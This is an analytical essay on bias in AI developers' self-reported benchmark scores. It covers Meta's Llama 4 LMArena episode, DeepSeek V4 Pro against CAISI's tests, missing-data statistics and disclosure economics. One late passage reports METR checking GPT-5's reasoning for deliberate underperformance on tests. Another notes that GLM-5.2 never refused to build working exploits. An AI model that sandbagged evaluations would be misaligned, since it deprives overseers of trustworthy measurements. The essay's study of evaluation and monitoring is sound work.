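Meta reported the best of several results for Llama 4 Maverick, which it released for download in April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version", which put Maverick second on the leaderboard. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later. The fall in rank looks larger than the difference in scores because many models were only a few points apart.

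LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, that version dropped from second to fifth. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena was changing its own policies as a result.

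The score of 1,417 came from an outside evaluator, so rerunning the experimental version would probably have confirmed it. As evidence about the downloadable model, the score was biased by the whole difference between the two versions, including the part that reflected a real difference in performance. This matches the last row of the checkpoint table, except that Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, so the difference could be much larger than between similar checkpoints.

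Meta responded that it experiments with many variants, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The article notes that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised models, and that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, also denied the more serious accusation that Meta had trained the models on test sets. He wrote that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to hosting services still adjusting their set-ups.

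In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave the Financial Times a different account of the launch. He said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had raised its scores by using different models for different benchmarks (quoted in Slashdot, *'Results Were Fudged'*). He was leaving to launch a startup (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, treat his remarks as an admission that Meta manipulated its results.

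LeCun's account doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can switch versions between benchmarks without training any of them on the test questions. The quoted remarks don't identify the benchmarks or the size of the effect. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's score for Maverick was 2.8 points below Meta's, a gap of one standard error, so that test shows no clear sign of a large distortion.

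Choosing a separate version for each benchmark can inflate a set of scores much more than choosing one version for all of them. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints on four benchmarks, where scores on each benchmark have a spread of 4 points across checkpoints and are uncorrelated between benchmarks. The checkpoints' average scores then have a spread of 2 points, and the best average is 3.1 points above a typical checkpoint's. If the developer instead picks the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, the four scores average 6.2 points above a typical checkpoint's. Even if luck affected none of the scores, no single model would have achieved all four.

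## What happens when the developer chooses which benchmarks to report?

A developer can give readers too high an estimate of a model's general capability by leaving out the benchmarks on which the model did badly, even if the developer tests only one model, runs every benchmark once and publishes accurate numbers. *GardenBench* (2026), a proposal for testing language models daily, describes this selective reporting as conventional practice.

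Suppose a model's general level, meaning its average score over a large pool of equally hard benchmarks, is 70%. The model is better at some kinds of work than others, so its true scores on individual benchmarks vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 8 points. The developer runs 20 of these benchmarks and publishes only the highest scores.

| Benchmarks published, out of 20 | Average excess over the general level |
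|---|---|
| All 20 | 0 |
| Best 15 | 3.2 points |
| Best 10 | 6.1 points |
| Best 5 | 9.7 points |
| Best 1 | 14.9 points |

When the developer publishes ten benchmarks, the average is about 76%, the same as the self-report in the running example, although nobody picked a lucky run or used a special harness. Adding questions barely reduces the excess, which is 6.3 points with 525 questions per benchmark and 6.1 with unlimited questions, because sampling error adds only a little to the scatter.

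An outside evaluator who reran the same ten benchmarks would get an average only 0.4 points lower, so the matched pairs would show almost no bias. Estimates of β and τ from matched pairs therefore leave out the bias from choosing which benchmarks to report, and anyone estimating general capability has to allow for it separately.

The published scores also look too consistent. They typically have a standard deviation of about 5 points instead of 8, which gives their average a standard error of 1.6 and a 95% interval of roughly 73 to 79, excluding the true level of 70. Most of the harm comes from not knowing what the developer left out. A reader who knew that the ten scores were the best of 20, and knew the 8-point scatter, could subtract 6.1 from their average and get an estimate with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, nearly as good as the 1.8 from all 20 scores.

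### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of benchmarks

In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a model with downloadable weights. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluated it the same month. CAISI (2026) judged that, on DeepSeek's own benchmarks, the model looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

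The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's data. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier in reasoning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* calls that range broadly consistent with outside estimates of a seven-month American lead.

DeepSeek's main table doesn't look like a list of victories either. It has 22 benchmarks, of which 21 include a score for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro loses to Opus 4.6 on 13 of those 21. Most of the losses are small, though, and only two of the 22 benchmarks are also among the nine on which CAISI tested the model:

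| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | In DeepSeek's table? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% | No |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 74% | 79% | 81% | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% | No |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% | No |
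| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% | Yes |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% | No |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% | No |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% | No |
| Capability estimate | All five domains | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 | |

CAISI ran V4 Pro on hardware it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. It reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA Diamond score of 90.1% to rule out a faulty set-up. A reader who checked only that benchmark would have found nothing wrong with DeepSeek's report. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's reported 80.6% is about 7 points above CAISI's score, but CAISI's scores on this benchmark tend to be low for other models too.

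V4 Pro fell furthest behind Opus 4.6 on the hacking test, PortBench, and ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used a set of puzzles that few outsiders have seen. CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on it or published a score on it.

#### How CAISI estimated capability

CAISI used the item response formula introduced earlier, with a separate difficulty for each task but the same slope for all tasks. It fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. It rescaled the estimates so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

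The intervals of about 28 points are narrow compared with these gaps, but they only measure uncertainty for CAISI's chosen benchmarks and weights. A different set of benchmarks could shift the estimates by much more than the intervals suggest.

### Does committing to a suite in advance settle the matter?

In the open-model newsletter *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) argue that the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 benchmarks explain the large gap. They object that CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on V4 Pro and extrapolated the rest, and that it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

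A rough calculation from CAISI's table supports the point about the three benchmarks. When all tasks have the same slope, an item response model uses only the weighted total of a model's successes, so weighted averages show where the gap comes from:

| Weighting | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each domain | 63% | 71% | 8 points |
| Equal weight for each benchmark | 72% | 77% | 5 points |
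| Equal weight for each domain, without the three disputed benchmarks | 84% | 85% | 1 point |

When every domain has equal weight, the hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 each count for a fifth of the average, because each is the only benchmark in its domain here. Each mathematics test counts for a fifteenth.

But the six remaining benchmarks are poor at detecting a gap. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both score 96% on PUMaC, while GPT-5.5 leads by 34 points on PortBench. All three mathematics tests are close to saturation, and the item response formula implies that tests separate strong models best when scores are near 50%. So it is reasonable for the three disputed benchmarks to have the most influence. They leave little doubt that V4 Pro trailed in the skills they test, but the size of its overall lag depends on how much those skills should count.

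Brand and Lambert also object to the harness. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent and a fixed budget, whereas developers train their models to work in richer coding tools. This setup could have lowered any model's score, so it isn't obvious whether it widened or narrowed the gap. They cite the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has put the best open models 3 to 7 months behind closed ones since early 2025. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, had already warned that a single "distance" doesn't show which capabilities the models cover.

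CAISI responds to suspicions of cherry-picking by saying that it committed to its benchmark suite before seeing the results. If it kept to that commitment, it can't have chosen the three benchmarks because V4 Pro did badly on them, and the main source of bias in the 20-benchmark example doesn't apply. Outsiders could check this more easily if evaluators published dated lists of their benchmarks.

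Committing to a suite in advance doesn't make it representative, since the suite can still happen to favour one company's strengths. The commitment also covers only the benchmarks, so the weights, the harness and the scoring rules still need their own justification. The evaluator can also still present the results selectively. CAISI's chart of the two suites shows DeepSeek's benchmarks beside the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags, but omits the science and mathematics tests on which V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6. The capability estimates do include those tests.

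Benchmark suites also change between reports. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 has no ARC-AGI-2 results and adds the hacking test ExploitBench, so "overall capability" covers slightly different skills in the two reports.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians call scores missing at random if, given what a reader already knows, the chance that a score is missing doesn't depend on what the score would have been. For example, a text-only model has no score on image benchmarks, and knowing that it is text-only fully explains the gap. Scores are missing not at random if that chance does depend on the unseen score, as when a developer withholds bad results.

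The difference shows up in the likelihood. Let f(x | θ) be the probability density of a score x for a model with general level θ, and let g(x) be the probability that the developer publishes a score of x. A published score contributes f(x | θ) g(x) to the likelihood. An unpublished one contributes the total probability of all the scores the developer might have withheld:

L(θ) = [ product over published scores of f(x | θ) g(x) ] × [ product over unpublished scores of ∫ f(x | θ)(1 − g(x)) dx ].

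If g is the same for every x, each integral equals 1 − g and doesn't depend on θ, so the reader can use the published scores alone. Many fitting methods do this automatically. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026), for instance, computes the likelihood from observed answers only. That is harmless for a leaderboard that gives every model the same questions, but not for scores that developers chose to publish.

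If g rises with x, ignoring the gaps biases the estimate upwards. Suppose the developer in the 20-benchmark example publishes every score above 70%, and ten scores averaging 76.4% clear that bar. A reader with no prior opinion about θ could analyse them in several ways:

| What the reader assumes | Estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The gaps are random | 76.4 | 2.5 |
| The developer withheld scores below 70, number unknown | 70.0 | 4.2 |
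| The developer withheld ten scores below 70 | 70.0 | 2.0 |
| Nothing is missing (all 20 scores published) | 70.0 | 1.8 |

Knowing that ten results are missing halves the standard error, even when the missing scores are unknown. A developer that listed every benchmark it ran but withheld the bad scores would still give readers most of the information.

### What makes the selection model identifiable

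Readers seldom know the publication rule. The best-known method for estimating it comes from the economist James Heckman, who in 1979 proposed modelling the outcome and the selection together. In the version set out by Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, each case has a score, y = f(x) + ε, and a tendency to be published, wγ + u. The score appears only if that tendency is above zero. Here x and w are known features of the case, γ holds their weights, and ε and u are normal errors with correlation ρ. The average published score is then

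f(x) + ρσλ, with λ = φ(wγ)/Φ(wγ),

where σ is the SD of ε, and φ and Φ are again the height of the normal curve and the area to its left. When ρ = 0 the scores are missing at random and the extra term disappears. With the 8-point scatter of the example, the bias in points is:

| Share of results published | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
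| 20% | 3.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |

The share published is fairly easy to estimate, but ρ is not. Ten scores averaging 76% could come from a model at level 70 with a selective developer, or from a model at level 76 whose scores vary less and whose developer published everything. The two cases differ only in the shape of the score distribution, which ten scores are too few to reveal. Even with more scores, the estimate of ρ would depend on assuming that the errors are exactly normal.

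A sounder basis is an instrument, a variable that affects whether a result is published but not the result itself. Howe, an independent researcher, tested this in a simulation with ρ = 0.9. In the regions where data were rarely published, 90% intervals from an uncorrected method contained the true value only 64% of the time. Heckman's two-step correction raised this to 89% when it had an instrument, but in a version of the simulation without one, the corrected intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

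Reweighting, a popular alternative, gives more weight to published cases of a kind that rarely gets published. It reached only 43%, even though Howe gave it the exact publication probabilities. If bad results are withheld, the few published cases of that kind are unusually good, so giving them more weight increases the error.

Howe also applied Heckman's model to real benchmark tables from Papers with Code, a website that collected results from research papers. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimate of ρ reached its limit of 1 or −1, which typically means the data can't determine it. The other estimates differed even in the direction of the bias, with ρ at 0.87 for one pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation.

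Howe suggests dataset release dates as a possible instrument. A benchmark that appears a week after a model's launch can't be in the launch announcement, however well the model does on it. But new benchmarks tend to be harder and less likely to have appeared in the training data, so the release date could affect the score unless the capability model accounts for both differences.

#### Learning the rule from independent tests

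Research on publication bias offers another way. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, so published estimates of effects are too large on average. Andrews and Kasy (2017) show in *Identification of and correction for publication bias* how to estimate the chance of publication as a function of a study's result, using either systematic replications or collections of studies on one question. They use this to correct the published estimates, and apply the method to experiments in economics and psychology and to research on minimum wages and deworming.

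An evaluator can do the equivalent of a systematic replication for AI models by running a fixed list of benchmarks, whether or not the developer reported them. If a developer chooses which benchmarks to report based on the results, its models should do worse relative to other models on the unreported benchmarks than on the reported ones.

CAISI's nine benchmarks allow a crude version of this test. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by an average of 3 points on the two benchmarks that also appear in DeepSeek's table and by 5.3 points on the other seven. Those seven gaps range from a 17-point deficit to a 5-point lead, so their average alone has a standard error of 3.7 points. One model and nine benchmarks are far too few to show that DeepSeek selected its benchmarks by their results. The pattern could also reflect a difference between public and private questions, which would be a shared error rather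 than a selection effect.

Ho and colleagues made a larger comparison and found only a slight difference between reported and unreported benchmarks. But they counted a benchmark as reported if even one of the eight companies had published a score on it. If OpenAI reports a benchmark and DeepSeek omits it because of a bad result, it still counts as reported for both. Their comparison therefore can't detect companies choosing different benchmarks to suit their own models.

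### Nine out of ten scores are missing

Developers report scores on only a small share of benchmarks. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) describes WildScores, a collection of 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores cover 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark, an average of 15 benchmarks per configuration. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, has covered 64% of a smaller table of 605 configurations and 14 benchmarks.

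In the worst case, a developer would have run all 148 benchmarks and published only its best 15, which would inflate its average by about 14 points given the 8-point scatter in the earlier example. But many of the missing scores must have harmless causes, since nobody runs every benchmark and many benchmarks are newer than the models. The real bias could be anywhere between zero and about 14 points, and we can't tell where from the table of published scores.

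Lin and Lin found that using more of the published scores improves predictions. They hid some benchmarks and predicted how models ranked on them, using either a curated suite of ten benchmarks or the full collection. In their stricter comparison, the full collection raised the rank correlation between predictions and results from 0.80 to 0.84. But the hidden results were scores that developers had published, so the test can't measure how well the method would predict results that developers withheld.

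The choice of benchmarks also changes how much each skill counts. DeepSeek's table includes three versions of SWE-bench, and two of its mathematics rows come from the same source, Apex. If every row gets equal weight, a developer can give its model's best skill more influence by reporting several benchmarks that test it. Lin and Lin reduce this effect by comparing the benchmarks' descriptions and dividing the weight among similar ones, so three near-identical benchmarks together count about as much as one.

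When three benchmarks test the same skill, the correction gives each a third of that skill's weight. If a developer reports only one of them, the skill gets a third of the intended weight for that model. Lin and Lin solve this by calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks its developer reported. A skill still gets no weight if the developer reports no benchmark that tests it.

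### What a missing score implies under a fixed rule

A missing score can be evidence. Suppose a reader expects a developer's score on a benchmark to be 60, with an SD of 10. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance the developer has run the benchmark, and that it always withholds scores below 60.

The developer then publishes nothing in two situations. With probability 0.2 it has no result, and with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 it has one and withholds it. Given silence, the chance of a withheld result is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Scores in the lower half of a normal distribution average 0.8 SDs below the mean, which here is 52. If there is no result, the expected score stays at 60. The overall expectation is

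(1/3) × 60 + (2/3) × 52.0 = 54.7.

The SD falls from 10 to 8.5, because silence makes very high scores less likely. More generally, if the developer has a result with probability q and withholds scores below c, the expected score after silence is

m − σ qφ(u) / (1 − q + qΦ(u)), with u = (c − m)/σ,

where m and σ are the mean and SD that the reader expected beforehand.

| Chance that the developer has a result | Withholds below 50 | Withholds below 60 | Withholds below 70 |
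|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.9 | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| 80% | 54.1 | 54.7 | 57.8 |
| 100% | 44.7 | 52.0 | 57.1 |

A missing score is the strongest evidence of a poor result when the developer always runs the benchmark and usually publishes the result. If a developer publishes only scores above 70 and most of its models score lower, most will have no published score, and one more missing score adds little information. A missing score is therefore more suspicious if the developer reported that benchmark for its last three models than if it has never reported it.

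An independent test can make a missing self-report almost irrelevant. In the running example, a reader who has seen the evaluator's score of 70% expects a self-report of about 74%, with an SD of 5.3 points. A score below 60% would be very unlikely, so if the developer published nothing, the chance that it was hiding a bad result would be only 1.5%. These figures assume that the developer keeps the same reporting rule whatever readers infer from it, but a developer that anticipates their reaction may change the rule.

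### Innocent gaps and the case of GLM-5.2

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists four possible reasons for a missing score: the developer didn't run the test, ran it but didn't disclose the result, or left it out for strategic reasons, or the test didn't apply to the model. Public records seldom show which reason applies.

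Some of the missing scores in their comparison suggest strong performance. The Indian company Sarvam AI reports 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, while none of the four frontier developers they examined reports either. The frontier models would probably do very well on both, but their developers have moved on to harder tests. A rule that treated every missing score as a sign of poor performance would underestimate the frontier models on these two tests.

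Some scores are missing because of technical problems. DeepSeek left blanks for two rival Chinese models because their APIs were too busy to answer. It also left GPT-5.4 out of its tests with a million tokens of text because the API failed on many queries. In its V4 Pro report, CAISI gives no ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.4 mini and mentions technical issues with that run.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how misleading it could be to automatically mark a model down for unreported results. Z.ai published no results on hacking benchmarks, resistance to attackers who try to hijack the model as it works, or safeguards against misuse. A suspicious reader might have marked the model down in all three areas.

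CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and concluded that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, roughly level with Opus 4.6. It scored 39% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, compared with an estimated 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was also probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. In safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to develop working exploits as an agent, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did.

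Z.ai may still have had a self-serving reason for its silence. It compared GLM-5.2's coding ability with that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on ExploitBench GLM-5.2 captured 21% of the available flags, while Opus 4.8 captured 38%. If Z.ai wanted to look equal to American rivals, it could have had reason to withhold that result. It may also never have run such tests, or may not have wanted to advertise hacking skills.

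DeepSeek's main table has no hacking benchmark either, and V4 Pro turned out to be weak in that area. Hacking results were therefore missing for both a relatively strong model from one company and a weaker one from another. If developers of open-weight models rarely publish hacking results, the chance that a given developer has one ready to publish may be closer to 20% than 80%. At 20%, with the same cut-off of 60, a missing result would lower the expected score only from 60 to 59.1.

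## What if the developer knows how the report will be used?

A developer that knows how readers interpret its scores can choose what to publish accordingly. If readers treat a missing score as a bad sign, the developer may publish a mediocre result that it would otherwise have withheld. If readers rely heavily on its reports, it has more to gain from exaggerating. The bias β and its uncertainty τ therefore depend on how readers use the report as well as on the developer.

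### Why sceptical readers might force full disclosure

Suppose a developer can withhold a score but can't falsify it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) show that sceptical buyers can force a seller in this position to reveal everything.

Suppose readers expect a score of 60, with an SD of 10, and know that the developer has run the benchmark. If they kept their estimate at 60 when the developer published nothing, every developer with a score above 60 would publish. The silent developers would then be those with scores below 60, which average 52.0. Once readers lowered their estimate to 52.0, a developer with 55 would do better by publishing, as would everyone else above 52.0. That would lower the average of the silent developers to 46.3, and the next round would lower it to 41.7.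 This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the worst possible score stayed hidden.

The argument has several premises, and each can fail for AI developers. One is that readers can trust what a developer publishes. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* stresses that the result depends on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. But a truthful benchmark score can still mislead readers if it is the best of ten runs.

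For the unravelling to be complete, publishing must also do the developer no harm. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that such harm, for example from helping competitors, stops the unravelling partway. If publishing harms the developer as much as a 5-point drop in readers' estimate would, the developer withholds scores below 48.7, about 13% of them, even though everyone knows that the result exists.

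Readers must also infer that a missing score is probably low. If half of them ignore missing scores and keep their estimate at 60, a developer that wants to raise the average estimate withholds every score below 53.9. The developer must also always want a higher estimate, which isn't true of tests for dangerous capabilities.

Businesses often act as if unravelling were incomplete. In 1998 the US National Restaurant Association opposed a rule requiring Los Angeles County restaurants to display their hygiene grades. The association would have had little reason to object if nearly all restaurants were going to post their grades anyway.

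### When readers can't tell whether a result exists

The remaining assumption is that readers know the developer has a result. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in a 1985 paper on company disclosures, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the analysis in 1988. If readers don't know whether a result exists, a developer can withhold a bad score and appear never to have run the test.

The developer publishes whenever its score is higher than the estimate readers would form from silence. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the cut-off c must therefore equal that estimate. The earlier formula for silence under a fixed rule becomes an equation for c:

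c = m − σ qφ(u) / (1 − q + qΦ(u)), with u = (c − m)/σ.

Here q is still the chance that the developer has a result. With q = 0.8, m = 60 and σ = 10, the solution is c = 53.6. About 26% of results fall below c, and they average 47.6. When the developer reports nothing, it is hiding one of these results about half the time and has run no test the rest of the time. The average across both cases is 53.6, which equals c.

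Developers would not keep following the fixed rule of withholding every score below 60. When no score was reported, readers estimated 54.7, so a developer with a score of 57 would gain by reporting it.

| Chance that the developer has a result | Equilibrium cut-off | Share of results withheld | Chance that silence hides a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59.1 | 46% | 10% |
| 50% | 57.2 | 39% | 28% |
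| 80% | 53.6 | 26% | 51% |
| 95% | 48.4 | 12% | 70% |
| 99% | 42.8 | 4% | 81% |

Even a 1% chance that no result exists lets the developer withhold the worst 4% of scores. A public record of which benchmarks the developer ran would raise q, the probability that a result exists, to 100% for those benchmarks, and the developer would again have a reason to publish its scores.

The equilibrium cut-off also gives the lowest estimate when the developer stays silent. A lower cut-off hides fewer bad scores, and a higher one hides some scores that are above the average for silent cases. A reader who knows q but not the developer's rule can therefore use 53.6 as the lowest reasonable estimate.

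Strategic silence also changes how to interpret a missing report when an independent test exists. In the running example, with a fixed cut-off of 60, the evaluator's score of 70% made silence almost irrelevant. But if the developer has also seen that score, its cut-off rises to 70.8, and silence again hides a result about half the time. Silence then lowers the estimate of θ from 69.2 to 68.2.

### When the developer can inflate the score

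A developer can also push its score up by tuning prompts, trying more harnesses or training on similar questions. All of this costs money and risks its reputation. In 2000 Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia analysed the same trade-off for company managers who can bias their earnings reports. A simple version of their model shows how readers' trust affects the bias.

Let the report be s = θ + b, and let w be the weight readers give it, so that each extra reported point raises their estimate by w points. The developer gains x for each point of the estimate, and inflating by b points costs it b²/2. Its net gain is

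xwb − b²/2,

which is greatest when b = wx. The motive x is therefore in points too: it is the amount a developer would add if readers took every reported point at face value.

If readers know x, inflation does them no harm. Suppose x is 5 and the report contains no other error. Readers give the report full weight, and the developer adds 5 points. Readers then subtract 5 and recover θ exactly, so the developer has spent resources on an exaggeration that misleads nobody. But the developer can't stop inflating unilaterally, because readers would subtract 5 points from an honest score as well.

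Uncertainty about the motive is what does the damage. Readers can subtract the average inflation, but the variation around it looks like noise, with a variance of w² times the variance of x. The more weight readers give the report, the noisier it becomes. If both the prior for θ and the motive have an SD of 10 points, the best weight is

w = 100 / (100 + 100w²) = 1 / (1 + w²).

The solution is w = 0.68. If readers started by giving reports full weight (w = 1), the inflation would have an SD of 10, and readers would do better to cut the weight to 0.5. Developers would then exaggerate less, so readers should raise the weight to 0.8, which would bring back some of the exaggeration. These swings shrink until the weight settles at 0.68.

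An independent test changes the developer's incentive as well as readers' information. With a standard error of 3, the test reduces the variance of θ from 100 to 8.3 before readers see the self-report. The equation becomes w = 8.3 / (8.3 + 100w²), and w falls to 0.37.

| Other evidence | Weight on the self-report | SD of the inflation | Posterior SD for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.68 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
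| Prior and independent test | 0.37 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The test nearly halves the noise from inflation without any fine or public criticism, simply because exaggeration now moves readers less.

### Why an old estimate of bias can fail in a new setting

Matched pairs come only from models that outsiders have tested. If developers expect those tests, the pairs show how much developers exaggerate when readers have other evidence. The bias may be larger when readers have only the self-report, which is also when they most need to correct for it.

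Suppose matched pairs show an average inflation of 5 points with an SD of 3.7. In the model, developers with the same motives inflate their scores by an average of 9.2 points, with an SD of 6.8, when there is no independent test.

Readers will make matters worse if they apply the old τ to untested models. That τ, an SD of 3.7, seems to justify a weight of 0.88 on the self-report, but once developers adjust to that weight, the SD of the inflation rises to 8.8. The readers believe their estimate has an SD of 3.5, but its typical error is 7.8 points, even if they subtract the right average inflation. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

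How strongly AI developers respond in this way is unknown. They write most launch announcements before outside results arrive, so they can only guess which benchmarks evaluators will run. Many choices that raise scores, such as building a better harness, also improve the product, so developers would make them anyway. Surprise tests on benchmarks that outsiders rarely run could show whether the gap between self-reported and independent scores is larger on those benchmarks.

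Penalties reduce inflation but don't eliminate it. If the penalty for exaggerating is kb²/2, the developer adds wx/k points, which shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proves a similar result for companies that declare the mix of tasks their AI system will face. A regulator tests the system on the declared mix and later fines the company according to the squared difference between the declared and actual mixes. For a small misstatement, the gain is proportional to its size and the fine to its square, so the gain from a small enough misstatement always exceeds the fine. But a larger fine lowers the limit on how many failures the company can hide, and quadrupling the fine at least halves that limit.

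### When a low score helps the developer

A developer selling a coding assistant wants a high score. But on a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a high score may force the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. The motive x can then be negative, in which case correcting for the bias means adding points to the reported score instead of subtracting them.

The sign of the bias may be unclear if the same test result can impress security firms and alarm regulators, as a hacking benchmark score can. Suppose a reader thinks the expected bias is equally likely to be +5 or −5, with the usual τ of 4 either way. The bias then has a mean of zero and a variance of 16 + 25 = 41, so the self-report in the running example is worth about 47 independent questions instead of 105.

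Scores can also be too low by accident. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, with suitable prompts, tools and sometimes extra training. If developers do this poorly, they underestimate the model. The effect can be large. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between two harnesses. Matched pairs don't reveal this error if the evaluator uses the same weak set-up.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They warn that some developers publish results only for models with safeguards switched on. A model that refuses to answer scores poorly, but someone who later gets round the safeguards could still use its knowledge. Readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects limited ability, poor elicitation or refusals. Under the standard, developers should therefore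 state which safeguards were active and how they elicited the model's abilities.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and they predate the standard. None gave full details of elicitation or specified concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

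One of their examples shows how the test format can hide an improvement. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory work, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, using a format with a single correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, recommended a harder version in which a model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling, which corresponds to a slope κ near zero. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so the choice of format isn't evidence that OpenAI intended to mislead.

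Missing context can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

A developer's omissions are hard to interpret here because it may be withholding details that would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and publish a statement from it. Readers would then know that the evidence exists and that someone outside the company has seen it.

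A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. When METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which are themselves a self-report, increased METR's confidence in the measured capabilities.

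### Anthropic's report on its own acceleration

In autumn 2026, METR could compare what a developer told the public with what it told an evaluator. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had set a threshold of AI letting it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time it reaches that threshold.

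The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low. The private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

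A true statement that leaves out the number can move readers' estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose a reader expects a factor of 1.5, with an SD of 0.4, and thinks the company's estimate has an error of 0.3.

| What the reader learns | Reader's estimate | Chance that the factor is above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 11% |
| The company's estimate is below 2 | 1.4 | 4% |
| The company's estimate is 1.97 | 1.8 | 20% |

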